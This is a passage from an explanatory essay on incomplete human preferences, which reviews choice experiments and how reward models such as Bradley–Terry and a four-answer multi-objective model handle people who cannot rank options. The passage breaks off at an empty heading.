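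Someone who experiments makes a recognisable pattern of choices. Suppose Maya likes soup best for lunch, then salad, then a sandwich, and on one day in ten she tries the second-best thing available. She will sometimes choose the sandwich when the only other option is soup or salad, because it is then second best. But she will never choose it when the café has all three, because it is third best. If she were instead choosing at random because she had no preference, she should sometimes choose the sandwich from the full menu too.

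These tests for indifference and indecision depend only on whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often. Someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 passes the test for indifference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. This limitation matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry formula gives both options some chance of being chosen in every comparison, so choices that follow it always pass the test for indifference, however lopsided they are.

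People can also give conflicting answers when researchers ask about the same preference in different ways. Cailloux and Destercke describe experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared choosing with *matching*, in which people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. We could ask Maya what cost score would make flat A as good as flat B. If she says 9, she must prefer B, because A scores only 8. Yet she might pick A when we ask her to choose. Tversky and colleagues found that the two methods give systematically different answers, and Cailloux and Destercke think that such reversals can indicate that a person lacks a clear preference.

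If Maya has a gap in her preferences, she could easily contradict herself in this way. The matching score is about 6.3 at a weight of 0.6 and 10.5 at 0.4, so any answer between them reflects a weight she accepts. But someone with a definite preference might also contradict herself if matching is hard or draws her attention to the rent.

### Paying to postpone

A more direct approach is to let people decline to choose. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) assumes that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either option now. To test this, researchers invited people to two sessions a week apart and asked them to choose between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes.

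For example, the choice might be between £10 and an even chance of £4 or £20. A participant could commit to either option immediately and receive a small extra payment, or forgo the payment and keep both options open until the second session. An indifferent person should take the payment, since she has nothing to gain by waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, report that people did postpone at a small cost, and conclude that their preferences were "significantly incomplete". People were similarly indecisive about lotteries with different levels of risk.

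These results are good evidence against indifference, but whether they show gaps depends on Danan's assumption. Danan connects this assumption with the traditional explanation that people keep their options open because they are uncertain about their own tastes. A principal who waits because she expects to discover what she wants is herself uncertain, and she may come to have a preference later.

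*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested postponement with goods instead of lotteries. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset every time, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone chose again from one randomly selected menu, and one participant in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners lost some money if they had postponed when they first saw that menu, and more if they had changed their mind since then.

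The analysis covered 282 people across two experiments. Of the 154 who were allowed to postpone, 35% did so at least once, and those people postponed at almost half of their menus. However, postponing cost little. In the second experiment, the 50p charge applied to only one menu in 26 and one participant in four, so the average cost of postponing a choice was about half a penny.

Postponing could also save money. Participants in the second experiment had to pay £6 to change their minds, so someone willing to pay that had a financial reason to postpone if she thought there was more than a one-in-twelve chance that her preference would change. Such a person might be unsure of her preference without having a gap.

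People who had to choose were less consistent. Of these people, 57% never contradicted themselves, for example by choosing headset A over B from one menu and B over A from another, compared with 71% of those who could postpone. The difference was mostly among people whose answers to a personality questionnaire suggested they were indecisive. Of this group, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose, compared with 78% when they could postpone. Decisive people were about equally consistent either way. Forced choices may therefore give an assistant its least reliable data about the people most likely to have no preference.

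Some of the inconsistency went away with practice. Among people who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, even though they learned nothing new about the headsets. They may have been working out what they had preferred all along, or forming preferences as they went.

### Ticking more than one box

Gerasimou tried to separate indifference from indecision in the same person with an experiment that let people choose several options at once. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants near the University of St Andrews. Each of the 282 participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs. Half had to tick at least one pair every time, and the other half could postpone the choice.

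Participants' choices from one menu were actually carried out. A participant who had ticked everything on it got a random pair, while one who had ticked only some pairs made a final choice. Everyone started with £2.40 in cash. They lost 30p if they had postponed, and £1.20 if their final choice was a pair they had not ticked. Someone who preferred one pair therefore had a reason not to tick everything, since she might get a worse one.

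Gerasimou compared each person's decisions with three models:

- In *utility maximisation*, the person has complete preferences and ticks all her favourites.
- In *undominated choice*, her preferences have gaps, and she ticks every option that no other option beats.
- In *dominant choice*, her preferences also have gaps, but she ticks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. If there is no such option, she postpones.

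A person who can't rank two pairs of cards would tick both under the second model, but so would an indifferent person. Under the third model, dominant choice, the person who can't rank them would postpone, so this model gives clearer evidence. Under it, two options are equally good to a person if she always takes or rejects them together when both are available, and she can't rank them if she never takes either when the other is available.

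Nine people gave uninformative answers, such as postponing every time, which left 273 people. Gerasimou counted a person's choices as well explained if they were at most five mistakes away from a model's predictions, with partial mistakes counting as fractions. None of the 10,000 simulated people who chose at random came within 13 mistakes of any model.

| Best explanation | Had to choose (138 people) | Could postpone (135 people) |
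|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 |
| Gaps, with undominated choice | 16 | 7 |
| Gaps, with dominant choice | 0 | 37 |
| None of the three | 61 | 61 |

About 55% of people were well explained by one of the models, and Gerasimou's 2026 summary of the data divides them into 33% with complete preferences and 22% with incomplete ones. Models that allow incomplete preferences best explained 12% of the people who had to choose and 33% of those who could postpone. These two groups took part on different dates, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the simplest explanation is that some people who had to choose had no preference between certain cards and no good way to express that.

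Of the 37 people who fitted dominant choice, 30 had both gaps and indifferences, which suggests that people treat the two differently. Before this experiment, the distinction had theoretical support but no direct evidence from choices.

The results are less reliable for diagnosing any one person. Gerasimou repeated the analysis on the first and second halves of each person's decisions. Among people who could postpone and whose choices were well explained by a model, only 20% fitted the same model in both halves and overall. Another 23% went from a model with gaps to one with complete preferences, while 11% went the other way. Using half the data makes the results noisier, but some people may also have settled their preferences during the session. An assistant that recorded a gap after 25 answers might no longer find it after 50.

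### Other reasons for putting off a choice

People also postpone because they dislike everything on offer or because there are too many options. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) shows that these explanations predict different choices when we add or remove options. The three flats can illustrate this. As before, Flat C is better than both A and B at every weight Maya accepts.

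| Why Maya postpones | Only A available | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a gap between A and B | takes A | postpones | takes C |
| A and B are not good enough | postpones | postpones | takes C |
| More than one flat is too many | takes A | postpones | postpones |

Offering a single option therefore tests whether it is good enough, and adding a clearly better option tests whether the person is overwhelmed. Maya would behave the same way in all three cases whether she was unsure of her preferences or had a gap in them, so these controls don't separate uncertainty from a gap.

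In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues included menus with a single headset. They excluded 58 people who postponed choosing even from these menus, since indecision between headsets couldn't explain the delay. The second experiment had no single-option menus, so it couldn't identify such people. Gerasimou instead tried to make all the options attractive by using gift cards that local students could easily spend.

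Neither study supports the idea that people postponed because they had too many options. The number of headsets made almost no difference. With gift cards, people postponed at about 12% of menus with two pairs, 7% of those with three and 4% of those with four. Overload predicts the opposite, but the pattern makes sense if people had a few clear favourites, because larger menus are more likely to include one. One favourite among six options appears in a third of all possible menus of two and two thirds of all possible menus of four. These menus were small, however, and overload may matter more when a website lists 200 flats.

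Avoiding effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gerasimou put the option to postpone at the bottom of the list, where people often had to scroll to reach it, and nobody could leave in the first 50 minutes. People who postponed took about 6 seconds on menus of two and 13 seconds on menus of four, so they seem to have looked at the options first. But 21 people whose choices none of the models explained chose suspiciously often from the top of the list, as people might if they took the first acceptable option to save effort.

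A person may also like leaving a decision to chance. Cettolin and Riedl studied this in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) by asking people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. Both options had the same two prizes, and people could let a random device decide. About half did so more than once. An indifferent person should do this at no more than one set of known odds, because better odds would make her prefer the lottery.

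In a follow-up experiment, Cettolin and Riedl charged a small amount for the random device. Among the people who had used it repeatedly, about half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that those who never paid had incomplete preferences and that those who always paid liked randomising. Charging for the device can therefore help identify people who use chance only because they can't decide.

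Even the first group may not have had gaps in the sense used here. Like unsure Maya, they could not rank a known chance against an unknown one, and telling them the missing odds would probably have let them do so.

Other researchers have tried to measure the range over which a person is undecided. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe one method, in which people compare a lottery with a rising series of sure sums and mark where they are unsure. If someone is sure she prefers the lottery to £6 and £9 to the lottery, her range of indecision lies between £6 and £9. The method's weakness is that people earn no more by reporting this range accurately. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, planned to measure such ranges by letting people postpone some choices in a similar list. The ranges would describe each person's utility as an interval, much like the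 range of weights Maya accepts.

### Comparing a bonus, a price and new information

The experiments suggest three tests that we could give Maya while she hesitates between flats A and B. We could add a small bonus to one flat, charge her a small fee to postpone the choice, or give her relevant information. In the table, we assume that an indifferent Maya already has all the facts.

| Test | Indifferent | Gap | The principal's own uncertainty |
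|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus for one flat | takes that flat | may still have no preference | may still have no preference |
| Small price for delay | chooses now | may pay, or pick a flat now | pays if she expects to learn enough |
| Relevant information | remains indifferent | still has no preference | may form a preference that depends on the news |

The bonus is good at detecting indifference, but it can also make uncertainty look like indifference. If unsure Maya thinks a good recovery and a bad one are equally likely, both flats have an expected worth of 5.5, so even a small bonus will decide her choice. An assistant might conclude that she is indifferent and stop asking, although the surgeon's news would lead her to prefer one flat by a full point.

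The price for delay has the opposite problem, because people may pay it for reasons unrelated to a gap. Suppose unsure Maya thinks there is a 60% chance of a good recovery. Flat A then has an expected worth of 5.6 and flat B of 5.4, so she prefers A if she has to sign today. If she waits for the news, she can choose the flat that suits her, which will be worth 6 either way, so waiting is worth 0.4 points to her. In general, if the chance of a good recovery is *p*, waiting is worth *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. She would pay up to that amount even though her preferences are complete and she currently prefers one of the flats.

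If Maya has a gap and expects to be just as torn next week, she may pick a flat now rather than pay to wait, since waiting wouldn't help her decide. But she might pay if she hopes to make up her mind, or if she dreads blaming herself for a bad choice, which Gerasimou's 2016 paper mentions as a psychological reason for postponing. Neither paying nor refusing therefore proves whether she has a gap.

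Information separates the two cases more directly. If Maya is unsure, the surgeon's news should give her a preference. It shouldn't change anything if she has a gap in her preferences, because in that case she has already heard it.

The headset experiments came close to testing this. Participants in the first experiment knew that they could try the headsets on before their final choice, while those in the second received no further information. If people had postponed mainly to learn more about the headsets, they should have done so more often in the first experiment. They postponed at an average of 3.8 menus in the first and 4.8 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for the second experiment Costa-Gomes and colleagues also halved the price of postponing and raised the cost of changing one's mind. Both changes could have increased postponement, so the wish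 to try the headsets on may still have mattered.

A cleaner test would keep the prices the same and randomly assign people who hesitate either to receive information or only to wait. Suppose 40 out of 100 people in the informed group then stated a preference, compared with 25 out of 100 of those who only waited. The information would account for about 15 of the 40. The other 25 might have discovered a preference by reflecting or picked an option without having one, and the test wouldn't show which. The 60 informed people who still stated no preference would be the best candidates for having gaps, but only if the information had covered everything that mattered to them.

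## What can a system learn from people who are made to choose?

Many participants in those experiments could postpone a choice, but people who compare chatbot answers for a developer usually can't. The developer records which of two answers a person picked and trains a reward model to score that answer higher. If the person couldn't rank the two and picked one anyway, the record looks the same as if they had preferred it.

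### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains where the Bradley–Terry formula comes from. Each option has a strength, and the chance that someone picks it is its share of the two options' combined strength. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, people pick A 75% of the time. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score *r*, so the chance of picking A becomes 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Only the difference between the scores matters. People pick A 56% of the time if its score is 0.25 higher than B's, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher.

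During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and adds that the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

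Suppose people pick A over B 56 times in 100. The penalty is lowest when A's score is 0.25 higher than B's, so the model treats A as slightly better and the 44 picks of B as noise, whatever the reason for the split.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) let people decline to choose. The researchers trained systems to control simulated robots and play video games by showing contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and could prefer one clip, call the two equally good or say they couldn't compare them. "Equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip, which trained the reward model to give the two similar scores. If a contractor couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data, so the reward model learned nothing from that answer.

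Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in scores grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is far better.

Choices can't determine both the average and the spread of a score, and they also don't reveal how noisy a person is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that when the noise can vary, choices identify only the difference in scores divided by the noise scale.

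### How two utilities can look like one

Benavoli and colleagues model the forced choices of a person with two conflicting utilities, *ν*₁ and *ν*₂. For Maya, these are a flat's scores for affordability and nearness. When she has to choose, she puts a weight *w* on *ν*₁ and 1 − *w* on *ν*₂. Because she has no settled weight, she draws a new one each time from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. The distribution has a mean *t* and a strength *s*, and the greater the strength, the less the weight varies.

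Let *d*₁ be option x's advantage over option y on the first utility, and *d*₂ its advantage on the second. A negative number means a disadvantage. She picks x when

*w d*₁ + (1 − *w*) *d*₂ > 0.

We can rewrite the left side as *d*₂ + *w*(*d*₁ − *d*₂), so a change in the weight matters more when *d*₁ and *d*₂ are further apart. If *s* is large, the weight approximately follows a normal distribution with mean *t* and standard deviation *τ* = √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*s*). The left side is then also approximately normal, with mean *t d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂ and standard deviation *τ*|*d*₁ − *d*₂|. The chance that it is above zero is

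*P*(x over y) ≈ Φ( [*t d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂] / (*τ*|*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

A person with a single utility *ν* who misjudges each option by a random amount with standard deviation *σ* picks x over y with probability Φ( [*ν*(x) − *ν*(y)] / (√2 *σ*) ). The probability for a person with two utilities has the same form, with the average utility *tν*₁ + (1 − *t*)*ν*₂ in place of *ν*. A person who has two utilities and makes no mistakes therefore looks like a person who has one utility and makes mistakes. This resemblance matters in the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, because a system there that is certain of someone's utility but thinks she makes mistakes will not defer to her.

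The two cases differ only in their noise, which is the same for every pair if the person has a single utility but depends on *d*₁ − *d*₂ if the person has two. The table applies the formula to Maya with *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 75, which gives her weight a standard deviation of about 0.058. As before, A+ is flat A after a rent cut that raises its cost score to 8.5, and A− is flat A after a rent rise that lowers that score to 7.5.

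| Comparison | Advantage on cost | Advantage on nearness | Average advantage | Noise | Chance of picking the first flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0.58 | 50% |
| A+ against B | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 66% |
| A against A− | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | almost 100% |

A+ beats B by the same average amount as A beats A−, but the noise is 21 times greater when the two utilities conflict. Noise can also be large without conflict. A flat that scored 10 points higher than another on cost and the same on nearness would produce as much noise as the comparison between A and B. But its average advantage would be 5, more than eight times the noise, so Maya would still pick it every time.

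Benavoli and colleagues point out that the result does not depend on this way of drawing weights. In many theories of choice, people first narrow the options to those that nothing else beats, then pick one by a secondary criterion, which need not be random. If Maya took the flat with the better photograph whenever she was torn, her choices would look decisive, and a reward model trained on them would give photographs a large weight.

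### Conflict or carelessness?

We can use the difference in noise to test whether Maya's hesitation comes from conflict. Suppose Maya with a gap draws her weight evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 at each forced choice. She picks A+ over B whenever the weight is above 0.476, or about 62% of the time. (The formula gave 66% because weights from a bell curve with the same spread are more often close to the middle.) A careless Maya, by contrast, has a fixed weight of 0.5 and answers with Bradley–Terry noise.

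| Comparison | Gap, fresh weight each time | Careless, noise scale 1 | Careless, noise scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A+ against B | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| A against A− | 100% | 56% | 62% |

Asking about A+ and B does little to separate the two explanations. Even if the assistant knew the noise scale was 1, it would need about 450 answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a gap. If it doesn't know the noise scale, the comparison is almost useless, because a careless Maya with half as much noise gives practically the same answers.

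The comparison between A and A− is much more informative. A *dominates* A−, meaning that it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. A is therefore better under every weight, so Maya with a gap picks it every time. A careless Maya with a noise scale of 0.5 would pick A eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The test still works if people slip occasionally. If we assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time, Maya with a gap picks A 95% of the time and the careless Maya picks it about 61% of the time.

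An assistant that chose its questions in the usual way might never ask this one. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 rank A and B differently, but both rank A above A−. A question that looks useless for learning her weight can therefore be the best one for learning whether her hesitation comes from conflict.

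The test assumes that carelessness affects all pairs equally. Suppose settled Maya has one exact weight but finds it hard to trade rent against bus journeys in her head. She will make mistakes when comparing A with B but not when comparing A with A−, just as if she had a gap. Passing the test shows that her hesitation comes from the trade-off, but she may have no gap and just be bad at working out what she prefers.

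### What a single score does to conflicting choices

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a condition for when one score per option can reproduce people's choices exactly. The odds of picking one option over another must equal the ratio between two positive numbers, one for each option, so the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Maya with a gap picks A+ over B at odds of 1.625 to 1 and B over A at even odds, so one score per option would require her to pick A+ over A at 1.625 to 1, or 62% of the time. But she always picks A+ over A, so no set of scores fits her choices.

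Developers can train a Bradley–Terry model on such data anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model then matches the true choice shares as closely as it can, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. If the data contain equally many comparisons of A with B, A+ with B and A+ with A, the best fit scores A at 0, B at 0.6 and A+ at 1.77. It predicts that Maya picks B over A 65% of the time, although she actually does so half the time. B gets a higher score than A because A loses every comparison with A+, while B wins some.

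If we replace A+ with A−, the result reverses. A beats A− every time, B beats A− only 63% of the time, and the fitted model now predicts that Maya picks A over B about 64% of the time. Maya's preferences are the same in both cases, so whether the reward model ranks A above B depends on which other flats the developer happened to include.

A poor fit is therefore a warning sign, although noise that varies between pairs could also cause it. A good fit offers little reassurance, because it can result from how the developer built the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the condition holds automatically if the winning and losing answers in each pair come from independent sources, as when a developer takes all the winners from a good model and all the losers from a bad one. In that case, the single score fits whether or not anyone has complete preferences.

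### Preferences that change from day to day

Suppose a changeable Maya always has complete preferences, but her weight on cost varies with her mood. After a bill arrives, it is 0.58 and she really prefers flat A. After a long phone call with her mother, it is 0.43 and she really prefers flat B. If her weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 when someone asks, she picks A over B 50% of the time, A+ over B 62% of the time and A over A− every time. These are the same shares as for Maya with a gap. The derivation by Benavoli and colleagues uses only the distribution of the weight, so it applies to both women, whether the weight expresses what she prefers at that moment or is just her way of getting the question over with.

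Asking Maya the same question twice in one afternoon might help tell the two cases apart. If she is changeable and her weight lasts all day, she gives the same answer both times. If she has a gap and draws a fresh weight for each question, she gives the same answer only half the time. But with a gap she might repeat her first answer to seem consistent, and if she is changeable her mood might shift between the questions. Repeating the question therefore measures how long a weight lasts, but not whether it was a preference.

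### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Watching Maya in more situations may not help, because of a result that applies to far more than gaps. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate what a person wants (the *reward function*) from how she turns those wants into actions (the *planner*). The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

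Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour if you choose a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour. If Maya signs for flat A, she may prefer A and choose well, prefer B and reliably choose the worse option, or want nothing and sign out of habit. Even an assistant that could predict everything she would ever do could not rule out any of these.

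Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. One of them is that Maya is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does. Reversing both her wants and her planner, so that she always tries to get what she doesn't want, makes the program hardly any longer. These results hold for programming languages in which such operations take little code.

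They also argue, without a proof, that a sensible explanation of a real person is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include differences like that.

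Two explanations of a person can predict the same behaviour and still call for different actions. This differs from physics, where it hardly matters which of two theories you use if they always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. An example from the discussion below that post is a person who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want it, or she may want to give it up but be unable to wake up without it. An assistant acting on the first explanation would buy more coffee, while one acting on the second would help her cut down.

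Armstrong and Mindermann assume that everyone has a single reward function, so their candidate explanations don't include a gap. Their one-line proof still works if we add it, because we can pair any set of utility functions with a planner that ignores the set and reproduces what Maya does. The assistant has to allow for gaps if some people have them, but this gives it more explanations to choose between without helping it choose.

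### Assumptions that would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The usual assumption is that people have complete preferences and make random mistakes. It decides between explanations of a person's choices only by ruling out in advance the possibility that some options are incomparable.

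One alternative is to assume that people's mistakes come from saving effort. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour models of this kind, which they call *resource-rational*. They argue that random noise can't account for systematic errors, such as those caused by a question's wording, and that a system can't learn a person's biases accurately without some limit on what those biases might be. If Maya's mistakes come from saving effort, they should become rarer when she has more time and more at stake. A careless Maya, or a settled Maya who finds the trade-off hard, would then choose more consistently between A+ and B. Maya with a gap would still pick A+ about 62% of the time, because she was not making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful about the related idea of treating people's biases as the best use of limited thought in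 the environment where they evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that people's goals differ from what evolution selected for.

Changeable Maya would pass that test too, since more time would not steady her mood. To exclude her, the assistant could assume that people's preferences stay the same unless they learn something new. Under this assumption, if Maya keeps reversing her answer about A and B after careful thought, she never had a preference between them. But moods do affect what people want, so the assistant would wrongly conclude that changeable Maya had a gap in her preferences, and might ignore one she held firmly that day.

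An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet from Bob. The same call could come from two different decision processes. If she wants his money, she estimates her chance of winning from the strength of her cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she estimates it from how confident he seems and calls if it is below half.

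If Maya were a program, we could look for a step that checks whether all her weights favor the same flat and picks arbitrarily only if they don't. Finding one would be good evidence of a gap. But if the program just drew a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and chose the better flat at that weight, we could read that step as a change of mood or as a way of picking without a preference, and even the complete program wouldn't tell us which reading was right. Reading a brain would be harder because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would first have to know what its internal signals mean.

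The remaining option, which also rests on an assumption, is to ask Maya whether she has a preference and believe her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so they reject relying on a person's own account of how rational she is. But Maya only has to tell an assistant whether she can rank two flats, which is much less than a full account of her rationality. Changeable Maya could say which flat she prefers today, and Maya with a gap could say that she prefers neither. In a forced choice, both have to answer "flat A" or "flat B".

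## What changes when people may answer "I can't rank these"?

If Maya could answer "I can't rank these", she wouldn't have to name a flat she doesn't prefer. But people can give that answer, just as they can postpone a choice, for reasons other than a gap in their preferences.

### What people do with an extra option

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. People saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could answer "flip a coin" instead.

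| Group | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Developers could drop the coin-flip answers, which would give the more popular patient 89% of the votes, or count each one as half a vote for each patient, which would give that patient 77%. In the group that had to choose, the same patient got 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods as ways of predicting the forced answers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice. People who would rather not choose may therefore still lean one way.

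One pattern in the answers is hard to explain as a gap. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most flipped a coin if they could. Nothing favours the heavier drinker, so the considerations don't conflict. People may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, or they may not have wanted the responsibility. Someone who chooses to flip a coin is expressing what they want to happen, which may differ from how they rank the patients.

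In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues compared five explanations of when people flip the coin. They fitted each one separately to the answers of 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once.

| The person flips a coin when | People this explanation fitted best |
|---|---|
| the patients have similar overall scores | 29 |
| the patients have very different overall scores | 11 |
| both patients have low scores | 8 |
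| both patients have high scores | 22 |
| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

Three standard models, including a neural network, fitted the other 36 people best. The explanation based on conflict fitted no one best, but this may not count against gaps, because it is a very demanding version of conflict. It predicts a coin toss between flats B and C because B is nearer, although Maya with a gap prefers C. Some of the 29 people in the first row may also have had gaps, since flats A and B tie at equal weights and the first explanation therefore predicts a coin toss between them too.

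Researchers also have to decide how to word the extra option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered language models an action ("Flip a coin") in one experiment and reasons such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" in another. Someone with a gap might accept either wording, or neither, so answers would be hard to compare across studies with different wordings.

### A model with four answers

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model for people who can give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

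The paper follows Tsoukiàs and Vincke in giving two sources of incomparability. A person may be unable to rank options because they lack information, face an ambiguous question or are somewhat irrational, or because they see a real conflict between the options. Drago and colleagues model only conflict. If Maya answered "incomparable" because she was unsure while waiting for the surgeon's call, their model would treat her answer as evidence of conflicting objectives.

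Their *multi-objective Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a separate utility for each objective. With two objectives, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the first option's advantages over the second. The four answers get these scores:

- first is better: (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2
- second is better: −(*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2
- equally good: *α*
- incomparable: *β* + *γ*|*d*₁ − *d*₂|/√2

The probability of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers. *α* and *β* describe how readily the person answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and *γ* describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

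To apply the model to Maya with a gap, we can use a flat's worth at a weight of 0.4 as one utility and its worth at 0.6 as the other. Those two weights are enough to describe her preferences. In the table, we multiply both utilities by 5 and set *α* = 2, *β* = 0 and *γ* = 0.5. As before, A+ is flat A with a cost score of 8.5.

| Comparison | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
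|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −5 | 5 | 2% | 2% | 17% | 79% |
| A+ against B | −4 | 6.5 | 7% | 1% | 14% | 79% |
| C against B | 3 | 12 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Two identical flats | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 71% | 10% |

The rent cut hardly changes the chance that Maya calls A and B incomparable, so the model passes the small-improvement test. The model also predicts that she will prefer C to B and call identical flats equally good.

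One weakness is that the score for "incomparable" depends on how much the two advantages differ, even when the objectives don't conflict. Suppose the first option is 10 points better on one objective and equal on the other. If *γ* were 0.8, "incomparable" would still be the most likely answer. With two objectives, keeping *γ* below about 0.71 prevents this. With four or more, no value of *γ* that meets the paper's basic requirements prevents it.

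### Why the fourth answer makes training harder

Those basic requirements concern extreme cases. The most likely answer must be a preference for one option when that option is far better on every objective, "equally good" when the options are the same on every objective, and "incomparable" when each option is far better on some objective. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can meet these requirements and also have a convex loss.

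A loss is *convex* if it is shaped like a bowl, so that training can move downhill without getting stuck above the lowest point. Suppose we record the answer "incomparable" and gradually change the two flats. At first A is much cheaper and B much nearer, then the flats are identical, and finally B is much cheaper and A much nearer. With the numbers in the table, the probability of the recorded answer falls from 79% to 10% and then returns to 79%. The loss therefore rises from 0.24 to 2.34 and falls back to 0.24. This hump means the loss isn't convex.

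A model could avoid the hump by keeping the probability of "incomparable" constant along this path. But the proof shows that if the other answers' penalties were convex, their probabilities would then have to be constant too. That would violate the requirement that "equally good" become the most likely answer in the middle.

Training may therefore stop at a set of utilities that is not the best fit. More data shrinks only one of the two parts of the paper's limit on the resulting error. The other part grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a method that finds the best fit in reasonable time if the number of features is fixed. They leave the problem open for three objectives.

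### What the four answers identify

With enough varied comparisons, the four answers identify the sum of an option's utilities, but they don't fully identify how those utilities differ from one another. Drago and colleagues show that we can scale those differences by any factor and divide *γ* by the same factor without changing the probability of any answer.

Maya's answers therefore can't reveal the range of weights she accepts. The table used weights of 0.4 and 0.6 with *γ* = 0.5, but weights of 0 and 1 with *γ* = 0.1 give exactly the same percentages. The unanimity rule ranks C above B under the first pair of weights but not under the second, because B is nearer. An assistant could therefore predict all her answers and still be wrong about which options are incomparable for her.

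Drago and colleagues fix *γ* in advance and recommend setting it at least as high as its true value. If the chosen value is too high, the learned utilities will be too similar. An assistant that maximises weighted sums of two such utilities will still get Pareto optimal policies, but they may cover only part of the Pareto front. An assistant that used the unanimity rule would also miss some of Maya's gaps.

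With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which one comes first. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities predict the same answers, so an assistant can't recover a person's individual objectives from the answers alone.

### Separating conflict from indifference

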